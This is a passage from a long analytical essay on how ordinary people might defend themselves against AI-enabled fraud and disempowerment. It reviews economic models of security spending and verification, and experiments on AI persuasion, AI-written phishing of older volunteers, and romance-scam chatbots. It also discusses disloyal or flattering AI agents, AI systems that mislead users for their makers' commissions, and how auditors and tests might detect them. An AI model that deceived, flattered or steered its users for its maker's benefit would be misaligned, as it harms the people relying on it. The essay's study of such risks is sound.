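Laws also protect people only if somebody wants to enforce them on their behalf. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts the paper's point that states lose an incentive to look after citizens once nobody needs their labour. It predicts extreme power for a small group rather than a loss of power for everyone, but that outcome would still be bad for people outside the group.

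In the comments, Jan Kulveit writes that property seems very secure in the United States and Britain, but only because the state enforces it. People who live on investments or on taxes on machines would rely on the state more heavily. The notes' author answers that property already depends on the state completely. That is true, but workers can also withhold their labour. A nurse who loses faith in the courts can strike or emigrate, while someone who lives on dividends has little leverage over the state except her vote.

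Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, describes an economy of brain emulations, computer models of particular people's brains. A typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a person. Old emulations lose their flexibility and retire to a slower life of leisure. There they face the same risks as retired people and have the same reason to want stability, which gives people some allies. Hanson still thinks the main danger is probably war or revolution among emulations, since a few millennia of their history might fit into a few ordinary years. He also warns that once machines do nearly all the work, people without sufficient assets, insurance or charity could starve.

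One remedy in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is for the state to tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new decision to redistribute each year. They would still need a state that kept the law in force and responded when someone stole from them. An indifferent state might never confiscate anything but still let the wait at the fraud office grow to a year.

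### An agent for everyone

Even fair laws are of limited use to people who cannot understand their contracts. An AI agent could read contracts for them, filter their messages and manage their savings. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compares such agents to venture capitalists, who already invest on other people's behalf, and suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a culture that people cannot take part in without AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says there is nothing wrong with that if the AI is aligned, and that refusing to hand over decisions may be a grave mistake because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

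Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies the idea to persuasion. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them. A person facing a super-persuader would then have the help of an analyser only slightly less intelligent than it. He gives the Taiwanese app Message Checker as an early example. It scans messages on the phone itself, so nobody else has to read them.

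The analyser may not need to be nearly as clever as the persuader. To counter a convincing story about a grandson in a foreign jail, it only has to notice that the caller wants money and suggest ringing the grandson's usual number. It would need much more ability to judge a pension plan, because no simple check can show whether the plan is sound.

Cotra's young heir, who cannot tell an honest manager from one who only seems honest, would have trouble choosing among such agents. Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, was comparing the heir to people who train an AI more capable than themselves by rewarding what looks good to them. The difficulty therefore starts in training, and the company selling the agent may not know whether it is loyal either.

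Competition could help by letting customers leave services that exploit them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people whom AI exploits will do visibly badly, while others copy those who flourish. That is plausible for an app that keeps its users awake all night, but less so for an agent that steers a client's savings into funds earning 4% a year when similar funds earn 5%. No single annual statement would look odd to her, but after thirty years she would have about a quarter less than if she had earned 5%.

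The same notes contain a less hopeful story, written to test the author's own optimism. In it, customers prefer agents that flatter them, and companies find that truthful agents make them look bad. The agents stay accurate on matters people can check but play down distant dangers. Some sellers stop offering truthful AI on certain topics. The author found this story more convincing than expected but still unlikely, partly because accuracy on checkable questions may carry over to others and partly because the companies' employees would want truthful AI.

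Agents could also check one another. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditing agent detects 80% of disloyal agents, and that a customer hires three auditors whose errors are independent. At least one will detect a disloyal agent in 99.2% of cases (1 − 0.2³). But if all three are copies of one model, they may miss the same agents, and the detection rate could stay at 80%. More auditors also produce more false alarms. If each independent auditor wrongly accuses 5% of honest agents, the three together will accuse about 14%. Somebody then has to decide which alarms to believe, and the heir is badly placed to do it.

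Human auditors could test an agent on staged purchases where they already know the best choice. They might place a cheap insurance policy beside a worse one that pays the agent's maker a commission, and see which one the agent recommends. The customer doesn't need to understand insurance for this to work. The test fails if the agent can tell it from a real purchase, and auditors would learn little from it about advice whose quality takes decades to show.

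Liability, by contrast, gives the maker of an AI agent a reason to find the agent's disloyalty. Consumers now bear the cost of their agents' mistakes, as Olson warned, but a law could shift it to the maker. Even then, courts can award damages only when someone notices the harm and proves it. If customers discover one overcharge in twenty, the penalty for each discovered overcharge must be at least twenty times the gain from a single one before overcharging stops being profitable. Large penalties might also lead makers to refuse risky customers or sell agents that do very little.

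Assadi argues that property rights for AI would give companies a stronger reason to solve alignment, since a company would need its AI to choose to repay the cost of training it. However, such an AI would be loyal to the company rather than to the person using it. A tenant, for example, needs an AI that is loyal to her even when the company that made it earns a commission from her landlord.

Competition, audits and liability would probably give the heir a decent manager for frequent, low-stakes tasks whose results are easy to check, such as blocking scam calls. They are much less reliable for the decision Cotra describes, where he entrusts nearly everything to one manager for years. Ordinary people can avoid part of that problem by using different agents for different jobs and keeping their savings somewhere simple enough to understand.

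### Whether defence has kept pace before

People would need loyal agents less if most attacks failed. The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok argues that technology has rarely changed the offence-defence balance by much. Computing has become ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware do not endanger a large part of the internet's economy. Between 1400 and 2013, armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft. The share of the world's population that died in war each year varied greatly over that period, but Tabarrok finds almost no long-run trend.

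He suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land he has taken, and a hacker needs secure computers of his own. A technology that makes attack easier therefore creates trouble for the people who use it.

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a published reply, disputes the use of war deaths to measure the balance, because strong defences can prolong a war and so increase deaths, as in the First World War. The reply also argues that a temporary advantage may be enough to cause permanent harm, since a people wiped out by an invader gains nothing when the balance recovers a century later.

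Its argument about biology challenges Tabarrok's explanation, which depends on attackers being as vulnerable to a weapon as their targets. An AI that made the air unbreathable would kill most people, but it might do little harm to itself if it no longer needed human labour. It could then use the weapon without first inventing a defence.

Some of this also applies to fraud. A program that imitates a grandson's voice cannot fall for the same call, but the criminals who run it and the staff of the companies that make voice-cloning software have parents and bank accounts to protect. As long as people profit from the attacks, they will want some defence against them. Tabarrok's explanation fails most clearly for machines that act on their own aims.

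### Losses that never reach the statistics

Low losses can mean that defences work, or that people have stopped doing whatever exposed them to attack. Suppose 900 people sell second-hand goods online. Before counting fraud, 600 of them gain $5 each and the other 300 gain $10 each. If 1% of the sellers lose $200 to fraud, total losses are $1,800. If the rate rises to 3%, each seller's expected loss is $6, so the 600 who gain only $5 stop selling. The remaining 300 lose $1,800 between them, so recorded losses stay the same. But the 600 who stopped had each been gaining $3 after the old expected loss of $2, so they lose another $1,800 in total, which fraud reports don't include.

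Some activities never begin because they are too risky. Without the encryption methods invented in the 1970s, people would have been foolish to send card numbers over the internet, and far fewer shops would have opened there. The internet would have been smaller, but its losses might have looked equally modest. Encryption shifted the balance between attackers and defenders a long way towards defenders, which counts against Tabarrok's claim that this balance rarely changes. But it also supports the hope behind his claim, because encryption let people do things that had been unsafe before.

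To judge whether defence has kept pace, we therefore have to look at activity and spending as well as losses. People buy and bank online far more than they did in the 1990s, which suggests that defences have been good enough for those purposes. Tabarrok also reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, nearly a fivefold increase. He thinks this roughly matches the growth of the economy and the rising share of it that is online. If so, this spending has risen about as fast as the value it protects, which is evidence against premise 4. But the budget doesn't include the hours ordinary people spend on passwords, or what they give up to stay safe, as with the elderly man who no longer answers his phone.

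### Giving both sides better machines

Buterin focuses less on the historical record than on what defenders could do with new technology. He is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though it also expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI could cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest could install filters and sensors in buildings.

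Buterin's rough estimates for airborne disease show how modest defences can combine. Better air quality might cut transmission by a factor of four. Telling infected people immediately, so that they can isolate, might cut it by three, and a simple boost to the immune system by one and a half. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, assuming that the measures do not overlap. He suggests that even if people did not win a biological war cleanly, a high chance that the attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI with much to lose.

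He is more confident about computer security. For a time, only attackers might have a superintelligent tool for finding software flaws. Once developers have such tools too, they can find the flaws before releasing the program. He expects two kinds of flaw to remain: those in parts of a program that do not matter for security, and those that arise because human intentions are complicated. He considers neither a threat to systems that keep people alive. However, everyday fraud often depends on misunderstood intentions. A caller can trick a grandmother into asking her bank to send money, and the bank's software will send it without any malfunction.

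Buterin says his defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. That AI must be unable to hack and disable every place's defences at once. It must also not have so much control over what people read and hear that it can convince them defence is pointless. He admits that the whole argument is speculative and that getting everyone to use protective AI quickly would be very hard.

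He also prefers measures that protect potential victims to measures that hunt potential attackers. This affects how easy life is to navigate, because people in a waiting room don't have to do anything for a virus-killing lamp to protect them, while universal surveillance treats everyone as a suspect. Premise 3 would still hold, because somebody has to buy the lamp, but the burden would be mostly financial rather than a loss of privacy or a refusal of service.

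### Which machines must be loyal, and who pays

Hanson's legal argument requires the least alignment. Machines can have almost any goals, as long as punishment deters them and no single machine can ignore the rest. But if AI systems also do the policing and judging, they must uphold the law even when they would gain by breaking it. People also need enough property to live on and an affordable way to defend it in court, because a right to their savings is of little use if recovering them would cost as much as they are worth.

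Delegation requires an agent that is aligned with its user even when she cannot check its work. She must also be able to afford one that is good enough for the task. A cheap filter that blocks nearly all fraudulent calls is useful no matter what agents other people have. In a rent negotiation, a cheap agent may still leave her worse off if the landlord has a better one, so differences in quality matter more there.

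Buterin's defences need some capable AI systems to stay outside the attacker's control and work honestly for defenders, but they do not need every AI to be aligned. Clean air in a public building and repairs to widely used software protect people who could not have paid for them alone. Personal protective AI is harder to distribute widely. If it cannot reach everyone in time, Buterin would settle for getting it to politicians, civil servants, programmers and others who make important decisions. That might prevent a catastrophe, but people without it, such as a pensioner with an old phone, would still have to judge for themselves whether a caller was really a relative.

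## Economic models of attack, defence and checking

A pensioner with an old phone has to decide how much to spend on protection. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) modelled a version of this decision for firms protecting data, and noted that the model could apply to other assets.

### How much protection is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb's model covers one period and one threat. An attack occurs with probability t and, if it succeeds, costs the victim λ. Her vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if she buys no extra protection. Her expected loss without that protection is vL, where L = tλ. If she spends z on protection, the chance of success falls from v to S(z,v). She should choose z to minimise S(z,v)L + z, the sum of her remaining expected loss and her spending on protection.

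Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on defence reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of money removes it completely. A defender should therefore stop spending when another dollar would lower her expected loss by only a dollar.

They examined two families of S, one where S is v/(az + 1)ᵇ, with b at least 1, and one where S is v raised to the power az + 1. A larger a means a dollar buys more protection. In both families, she should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of her expected loss, vL. This limit comes from the second family, where spending cuts the remaining risk at a constant proportional rate, k. The best spending, as a share of vL, is then ln(kvL)/(kvL), which peaks at 1/e.

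*SECAdvisor* (2023) gives a more general condition for the 37% rule, which is that the logarithm of S must be convex in z. Roughly, each extra dollar must not remove a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A fence that is useless until its last gap is closed breaks this condition. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to the model, acknowledges that the rule does not always hold.

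An example is S = v/(az + 1), with L = $10,000, v = 0.04 and a = 0.01. These invented figures might describe a woman with a one-in-five chance each year of facing a fraud that would cost her $50,000, and a 4% chance of falling for it if she does. Her expected loss is $400 a year. Spending $100 on protection halves that loss to $200. This brings her total cost to $300, the lowest possible. The table shows what happens if attacks quadruple, with and without better protection.

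| Situation | Spending | Remaining expected loss | Total cost | Share of a $10,000 income | Share of a $50,000 income | Share of a $200,000 income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $200 | $300 | 3% | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| Four times the attacks | $300 | $400 | $700 | 7% | 1.4% | 0.35% |
| Four times the attacks, protection 4 times as effective | $175 | $200 | $375 | 3.75% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
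| Four times the attacks, protection 16 times as effective | $94 | $100 | $194 | 1.9% | 0.39% | 0.10% |

When any protection is worth buying, the total cost in this example is 2√(vL/a) − 1/a. If a stays the same, her total cost grows without limit, though more slowly than attacks. A hundred times as many attacks would raise it to $3,900 a year, thirteen times what she started with. If a grows as fast as attacks, her total cost rises towards $400 but never exceeds it. If a grows faster than attacks, her total cost eventually falls.

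This makes it possible to test premise 4, that defence costs outgrow incomes and defensive tools. Once the numbers are large, her costs grow at about half the rate by which attacks outpace protection. If incomes rise by 2% a year, attacks would have to outpace protection by more than 4% a year for the burden to keep growing relative to income. In the second family, with k fixed, her costs rise only with the logarithm of attacks, so if attacks double every year, her costs rise by the same dollar amount each year. The 37% rule doesn't settle whether the premise holds, because it caps spending as a share of an expected loss that may itself keep growing.

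Her costs can also level off because she gives up whatever exposes her to fraud, as the second-hand sellers did. If online banking is worth $500 a year to her, she will close the account rather than pay $700 to keep it.

### Who bears a flat cost

The table assumes that everybody has the same amount at stake, which makes the burden twenty times heavier on an income of $10,000 than on one of $200,000. But poorer people usually have less to steal, so suppose instead that L is always a fifth of income. Someone earning $10,000 then has an expected loss of $80, or 0.8% of her income. Her first dollar of protection would save her only 80 cents, so she should now buy none. Someone earning $200,000 should spend $300 on protection, and his total cost, including his remaining expected loss, is $700, or 0.35% of his income. The burden is still more than twice as heavy on the poorer person.

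People who are very easy to deceive may be in a similar position. Gordon and Loeb show that in their second family, the best amount to spend first rises with vulnerability and then falls. With L and a as before, a person who would fall for half of all attacks should spend about $510, and one who would fall for 98% should spend about $3,380. One who would fall for 99% should spend nothing, because each dollar makes too little difference. A person like that needs a different kind of help, such as a relative who must approve large payments.

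All this assumes that the victim is *risk-neutral*, meaning she cares only about the average outcome. Gordon and Loeb say this becomes unrealistic for catastrophic losses, which they exclude from the model. Losing their savings to fraud would be catastrophic for a retired couple, so they might sensibly spend well over 37% of their expected loss to avoid it. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that the rule also assumes the buyer finds the best protection available for each sum. A firm can hire somebody to look for it, but a pensioner comparing four call-blocking apps may well pick one that does nothing, in which case *a* is zero for her.

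### Attackers who respond, and neighbours who pay

Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed, so attackers in their model don't react to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. In this model, a defender may sensibly spend up to the whole potential loss, and the Gordon-Loeb figures are too low across a broad range of vulnerabilities. In the worked example, the 37% rule would cap spending at about $147, but spending could reach thousands of dollars with a responsive attacker.

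However, attackers who respond to incentives can also give up. The automated voice scams whose costs Heiding and colleagues estimated would barely break even, so a modest fall in their success rate might make them unprofitable. A model that treats the threat as fixed would leave out this benefit and understate the value of protection. Which effect is larger depends on how much money attackers have to spare and whether they have a better use for it.

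One person's protection can also move an attack to someone else. Suppose the woman spends $100, lowers her own expected loss by $200, and the fraudsters she turns away ring her neighbours instead. If the neighbours' expected losses rise by the same $200, the street is $100 worse off. If every household then buys the same protection and the fraudsters ring more often, each household has spent $100 and is no safer.

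Protection can also benefit other people. If a criminal breaks into the woman's email, he can use it to deceive her sister, so a better password protects them both. Gordon and colleagues later added this kind of harm to the model. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), counting it raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of other people's expected loss. Nobody pays the woman to protect her sister, so she will probably spend too little on a password and too much on diverting fraudsters to her neighbours.

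### What happens when both sides try harder

Treating a as fixed also ignores that protection may become more or less effective as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study this with a function F(A,D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who invests D. In their example of a border wall, half a wall is of little use because an attacker can concentrate on the gap, and a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. The outcome may therefore change when both sides double their spending, even though the ratio between them stays the same.

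Their software model shows how the advantage can change hands. A program contains N flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has not found, so the number of usable flaws he can expect is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N,

where one unit of effort finds one flaw. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, one unit each gives the attacker 0.9 usable flaws. Five units each give him 2.5. At eight units the number falls back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero, because the defender has found everything. More effort helps the attacker at first, since the two sides rarely find the same flaws, and helps the defender once few flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling* and find it in a model of ground invasions as well.

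They list four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to hold it. With enough investment, she must be able to cover every point. Until she has invested that much, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and succeed at least partly if it succeeds at any point.

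Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Every interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time and the ship fires two at each incoming missile, 4% of the missiles get through, which is 4 out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000. The attacker therefore lands more missiles as both sides scale up together.

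Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing to future work, but their conditions suggest that different defences against fraud would scale differently. A filter that blocks 99% of scam calls resembles the interceptors, since it lets through one call when fraudsters make 100 and 100 when they make 10,000. Ringing back on a known number stops every caller who impersonates a relative, however many calls fraudsters make. But fraudsters can invent new stories, whereas the software model assumes that no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to gain a decisive long-run advantage only if defenders find flaws faster than new ones arrive.

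F(A,D) measures how often attacks succeed, but a defender who stops every attack may still have spent heavily to do so. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* illustrates this with a model of two states that choose how much to arm. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when the balance is intermediate, because deterrence requires heavy spending and any wars that break out are large.

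In the Gordon-Loeb example, spending on defence also rises and then falls as protection improves. With attacks at their original level, the woman spends nothing when a is 0.0025, because protection isn't worth buying. She spends $100 at 0.01, $75 at 0.04 and $19 at 1. Her total cost falls throughout, from $400 to $39, so unlike the states, she is never worse off with better protection. If the worry is about the hours people spend checking and proving who they are, the most tiresome period could come when defences are good enough to be worth using but still take a lot of effort.

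### When doing is cheap and checking is slow

Someone also has to check the AI agents that people use for protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the Gordon-Loeb rule to this task and advises organisations to spend no more than about a third of the expected harm on controlling their agents' actions. If an organisation can't reconstruct what its agents did, it can't estimate that harm, so it can't tell whether it is spending the right amount.

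Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think checking will become the main limit on the whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of human abilities.) They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

w(S) × t / S,

where t is now the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, S is the checker's experience, and w is what a checker with that experience charges. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. More experience shortens the check, but if a checker with twice the experience charges three times as much, the check costs half as much again.

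A made-up example shows why checking becomes scarce when machines make the work itself cheap. A lawyer who charges $200 an hour takes ten hours to draft a contract and one hour to check it, so the contract costs $2,200, of which checking is 9%. If a machine drafts it for $1, the contract costs $201, of which checking is more than 99%. The number of contracts anyone can rely on then depends almost entirely on lawyers' hours. But each contract is also 91% cheaper, so scarce checking makes life harder only if the number of things to check grows faster than the cost of each one falls. In this example, that would take about eleven times as many contracts.

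Catalini and colleagues expect a widening *measurability gap* between the share of tasks that machines can do affordably and the share that people can verify affordably, because machines will produce so much. Firms will still use machines for work in the gap, since they keep the gains while other people bear much of the harm. The result could be a *Hollow Economy*, with very high measured output but little real benefit, because machines meet the measured targets without doing what people wanted. For example, a firm's AI support agent might close every complaint within a minute but solve hardly any of them. Even with no criminal involved, customers would then have to find out for themselves whether their complaints had been resolved.

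They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so automating it removes their training, and senior experts help train their replacements by writing down what they know. They think AI auditors would not fill the gap, because of shared blind spots.

Three forces could prevent the Hollow Economy. Better *observability* would condense an agent's behaviour into signals experts can check quickly. *Accelerated mastery* would use AI-generated practice to train people who no longer learn on the job. *Graceful degradation* would make machines fall back on safe, cautious behaviour wherever nobody can check them. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to treat the means of verification as a public good and to make firms liable for the damage their agents do.

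The argument depends heavily on its production equation, which counts only verified machine work and treats the rest as accumulating waste and risk. But people rely every day on work that nobody has verified. Few customers inspect a plumber's joints, for example, and most of the joints hold. Firms also check samples, and an agent that doesn't know which tenth of its work they will check may have reason to do all of it well.

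The other choice is what to count as checking. Once a machine can reliably carry out a check, such as a standard test of a program, Catalini and colleagues reclassify that check as execution. Human checking is then whatever remains, so it is scarce partly by definition. How much remains matters, but the equations cannot determine it. If only a small and shrinking set of tasks remained, checking could be the economy's bottleneck while most people hardly noticed.

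Higher wages alone do not raise the cost of human checking as a share of income. If a check takes an hour and wages double, the hour costs twice as much but takes up the same fraction of the working week. That share grows only when people need more checks or longer ones. Both could happen under the reasoning of Catalini and colleagues, because machines would produce more to check and would take on work whose quality becomes clear only after years.

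### Agents that search and bargain

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same fall in the cost of doing things but reaches a more hopeful view. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that *transaction costs* shape how people organise an economy. These are the costs of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and making sure the other side keeps them. Presenting the work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) said that many of these are labour costs, and that capable machines would lower them, perhaps radically.

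Transaction costs account for much of the difficulty an unaided person has in navigating a market. Many people sign phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and phone companies profit from this. An AI agent that knew a customer's usage could pick the right contract. Because its time costs almost nothing, it could also read every review of a used car, or start bargaining over a summer rental eighteen months early with dozens of owners at once. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to be much less susceptible than people to advertising that carries no information. Because an extra copy of an AI agent costs almost nothing, they think providers will have less power to charge high prices than human agents do, unless an agent's performance depends on how much computing power it uses.

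Agents also create congestion by making applications easy to send. Suppose 100 people compete for 50 jobs and send five applications each, so that each employer receives ten. If their agents send fifty each, every employer receives a hundred. At five minutes per application, each employer's reading time rises from 50 minutes to more than eight hours, while the number of jobs stays the same. No applicant gains by being the only one to send fewer. An employer's own agent could read the applications, but careful applications would still have lost their value as a signal.

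Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making such actions costly again, for example by charging for each post. They cite the network company Cloudflare, which now lets website owners charge for each page that a machine collects. At one cent a message, a person who sends ten messages a day would pay about $37 a year, while the operator of a machine that sends a million a day would pay $10,000 a day. Such a charge is a defence cost that falls harder on machines than on people, contrary to premise 5. But it works only against attackers who need to send many messages. If a successful fraud brings in $1,000, a one-cent charge deters the fraudster only when fewer than one message in 100,000 succeeds.

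Sellers can respond too. Economists once expected the internet to make prices for the same goods converge, but it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues warn that firms may respond to cleverer shoppers by finding better ways to hide the true price, and that an agent with information about its owner's tastes may help sellers work out what she would pay. They also distinguish agents that customers bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends out. Bowling-shoe agents are convenient and may have better information about the platform, but they may also steer customers towards whatever suits it. One of the five authors works for Amazon, which has an interest in which kind customers use. Shahidi and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare an empirical question.

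### Why the two papers come apart

Shahidi and colleagues deliberately leave out superintelligence and mostly discuss tasks with quick feedback. For example, a traveller whose agent books the wrong train finds out that day. Such work is easy to verify under Catalini and colleagues' formula, so the two papers agree about it. They differ on pensions, medical advice and long contracts, where errors take years to appear. For train tickets, agents could raise the protection a dollar buys about as fast as attacks grow, and costs would level off, but protection for pensions would improve only as fast as human checking did, and attacks or bad advice could increase faster.

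They also differ over how people come to trust an agent. Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers to rely on benchmarks and word of mouth, and they acknowledge that making agents faithful is an unsolved problem. If it stays unsolved, somebody will have to monitor the agents that save people the work of searching. Catalini and colleagues assign that monitoring to human experts, who are scarce. Their conclusions would be much less pessimistic if one check could serve many people. No ordinary household could afford a $1 million expert review, but split among a million users of the same agent, it would cost $1 each. The saving lasts only while the agent stays the same. A provider that updates its model every month would need either twelve reviews a year or a cheap way to show that an update had not changed whose interests the agent serves.

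## Experiments with machines that persuade people or bargain for them

Experimenters have begun to measure how often an attack succeeds and how well an AI agent serves its owner, both of which the economic models take as given.

### Machines against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading AI models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The researchers analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a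 non-political topic.

The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 entrants in a three-week persuasion tournament.

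| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of these leads is plausibly due to chance. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on which group that person came from.

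Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed had a much larger effect, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. Participants whose partner made more false claims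 were barely more likely to think their partner had lied.

That last result supports premise 2, that unaided people cannot reliably detect or resist machines that act against them. A messaging service could impose the same speed limit to protect its users, but a slowed machine would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion, and the limit would also slow every honest machine.

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI's advantage in changing opinions extended to persuading people to donate money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

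Giving part of an unexpected pound to a well-known charity is easy and often a good idea, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many people would send a stranger their savings. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that people may be more persuasive by voice or face to face, and that all their persuaders were strangers to the participants. A daughter warning her father that a caller is lying has the advantage of already knowing him.

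### Scam emails to older volunteers

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested whether scam emails written by AI could deceive older people. They recruited 108 volunteers through two seniors' organisations in California, describing the project as a behavioural study on emails. Each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in total. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

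The success rate per email was therefore about 4.5%. If each email independently had that chance of fooling a given person, twenty emails would fool her at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60%. In practice some people click on many such emails and others on almost none, so twenty emails would fool fewer than 60% of people, and some of them more than once. But a defence that works 19 times out of 20 can still be poor when another attempt costs the attacker almost nothing.

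The trial had no emails written by people, so it cannot show whether machines write better scams. The spear-phishing trial by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues did compare the two, and 54% of recipients clicked whether the emails came from human experts or a fully automated system. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the first report of that trial, adds that 56% clicked when a person could correct the AI's emails before sending them, so human help barely raised the click rate.

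Tailoring may partly explain the gap between 54% and 11%, since the spear-phishing emails drew on research about each recipient, while the older volunteers received emails built from templates. The two trials also recruited different people. Heiding and Lermen think their own figure is probably too low, because volunteers knew they were in a study about email and received several odd messages within days, which may have made them unusually careful.

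In another respect 11% is too high, because not everyone who clicks goes on to pay. One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers he had fallen for a real scam but lost no money because his bank declined the transaction, a safeguard that worked without any action on his part.

### How long the influence lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments responded, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not the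 follow-up.

The effect of a single conversation fades, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to change what a population believes. The persuader has to keep repeating the conversation, and people outside a paid study can stop replying. A machine can repeat it as often as people will listen, but no one has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether listeners grow tired of the conversations.

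Persuasion's tendency to fade is much less reassuring in cases of fraud. A scammer who tells a grandmother a false story about her grandson needs her to believe it only until the courier has left with the cash. An election campaign, too, may need to hold a voter's opinion only until polling day.

Other frauds depend on trust that grows over weeks. In romance-baiting, criminals befriend or court victims by text, then steer them towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 participants that they would chat with two people for a week, but one of the two was an AI. Participants reported trusting the AI more than the human, and 46% complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's.

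With so few participants, each person changes these percentages by about five points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The experiment also lasted only a week, while Barnes had months in mind when she described companions with as much influence as a charismatic partner. Still, it comes closer to her fear than any test of a single conversation, and its result is consistent with that fear. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations, and they estimate that 87% of the labour is routine conversation that a machine could take over.

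### A market run by AI agents

People who are easy to persuade might do better to let an AI agent deal with strangers for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a December 2025 test in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting them again. In the market whose deals were real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

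Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The same people offered the same goods in every copy, so the differences between agents are unlikely to come from their owners.

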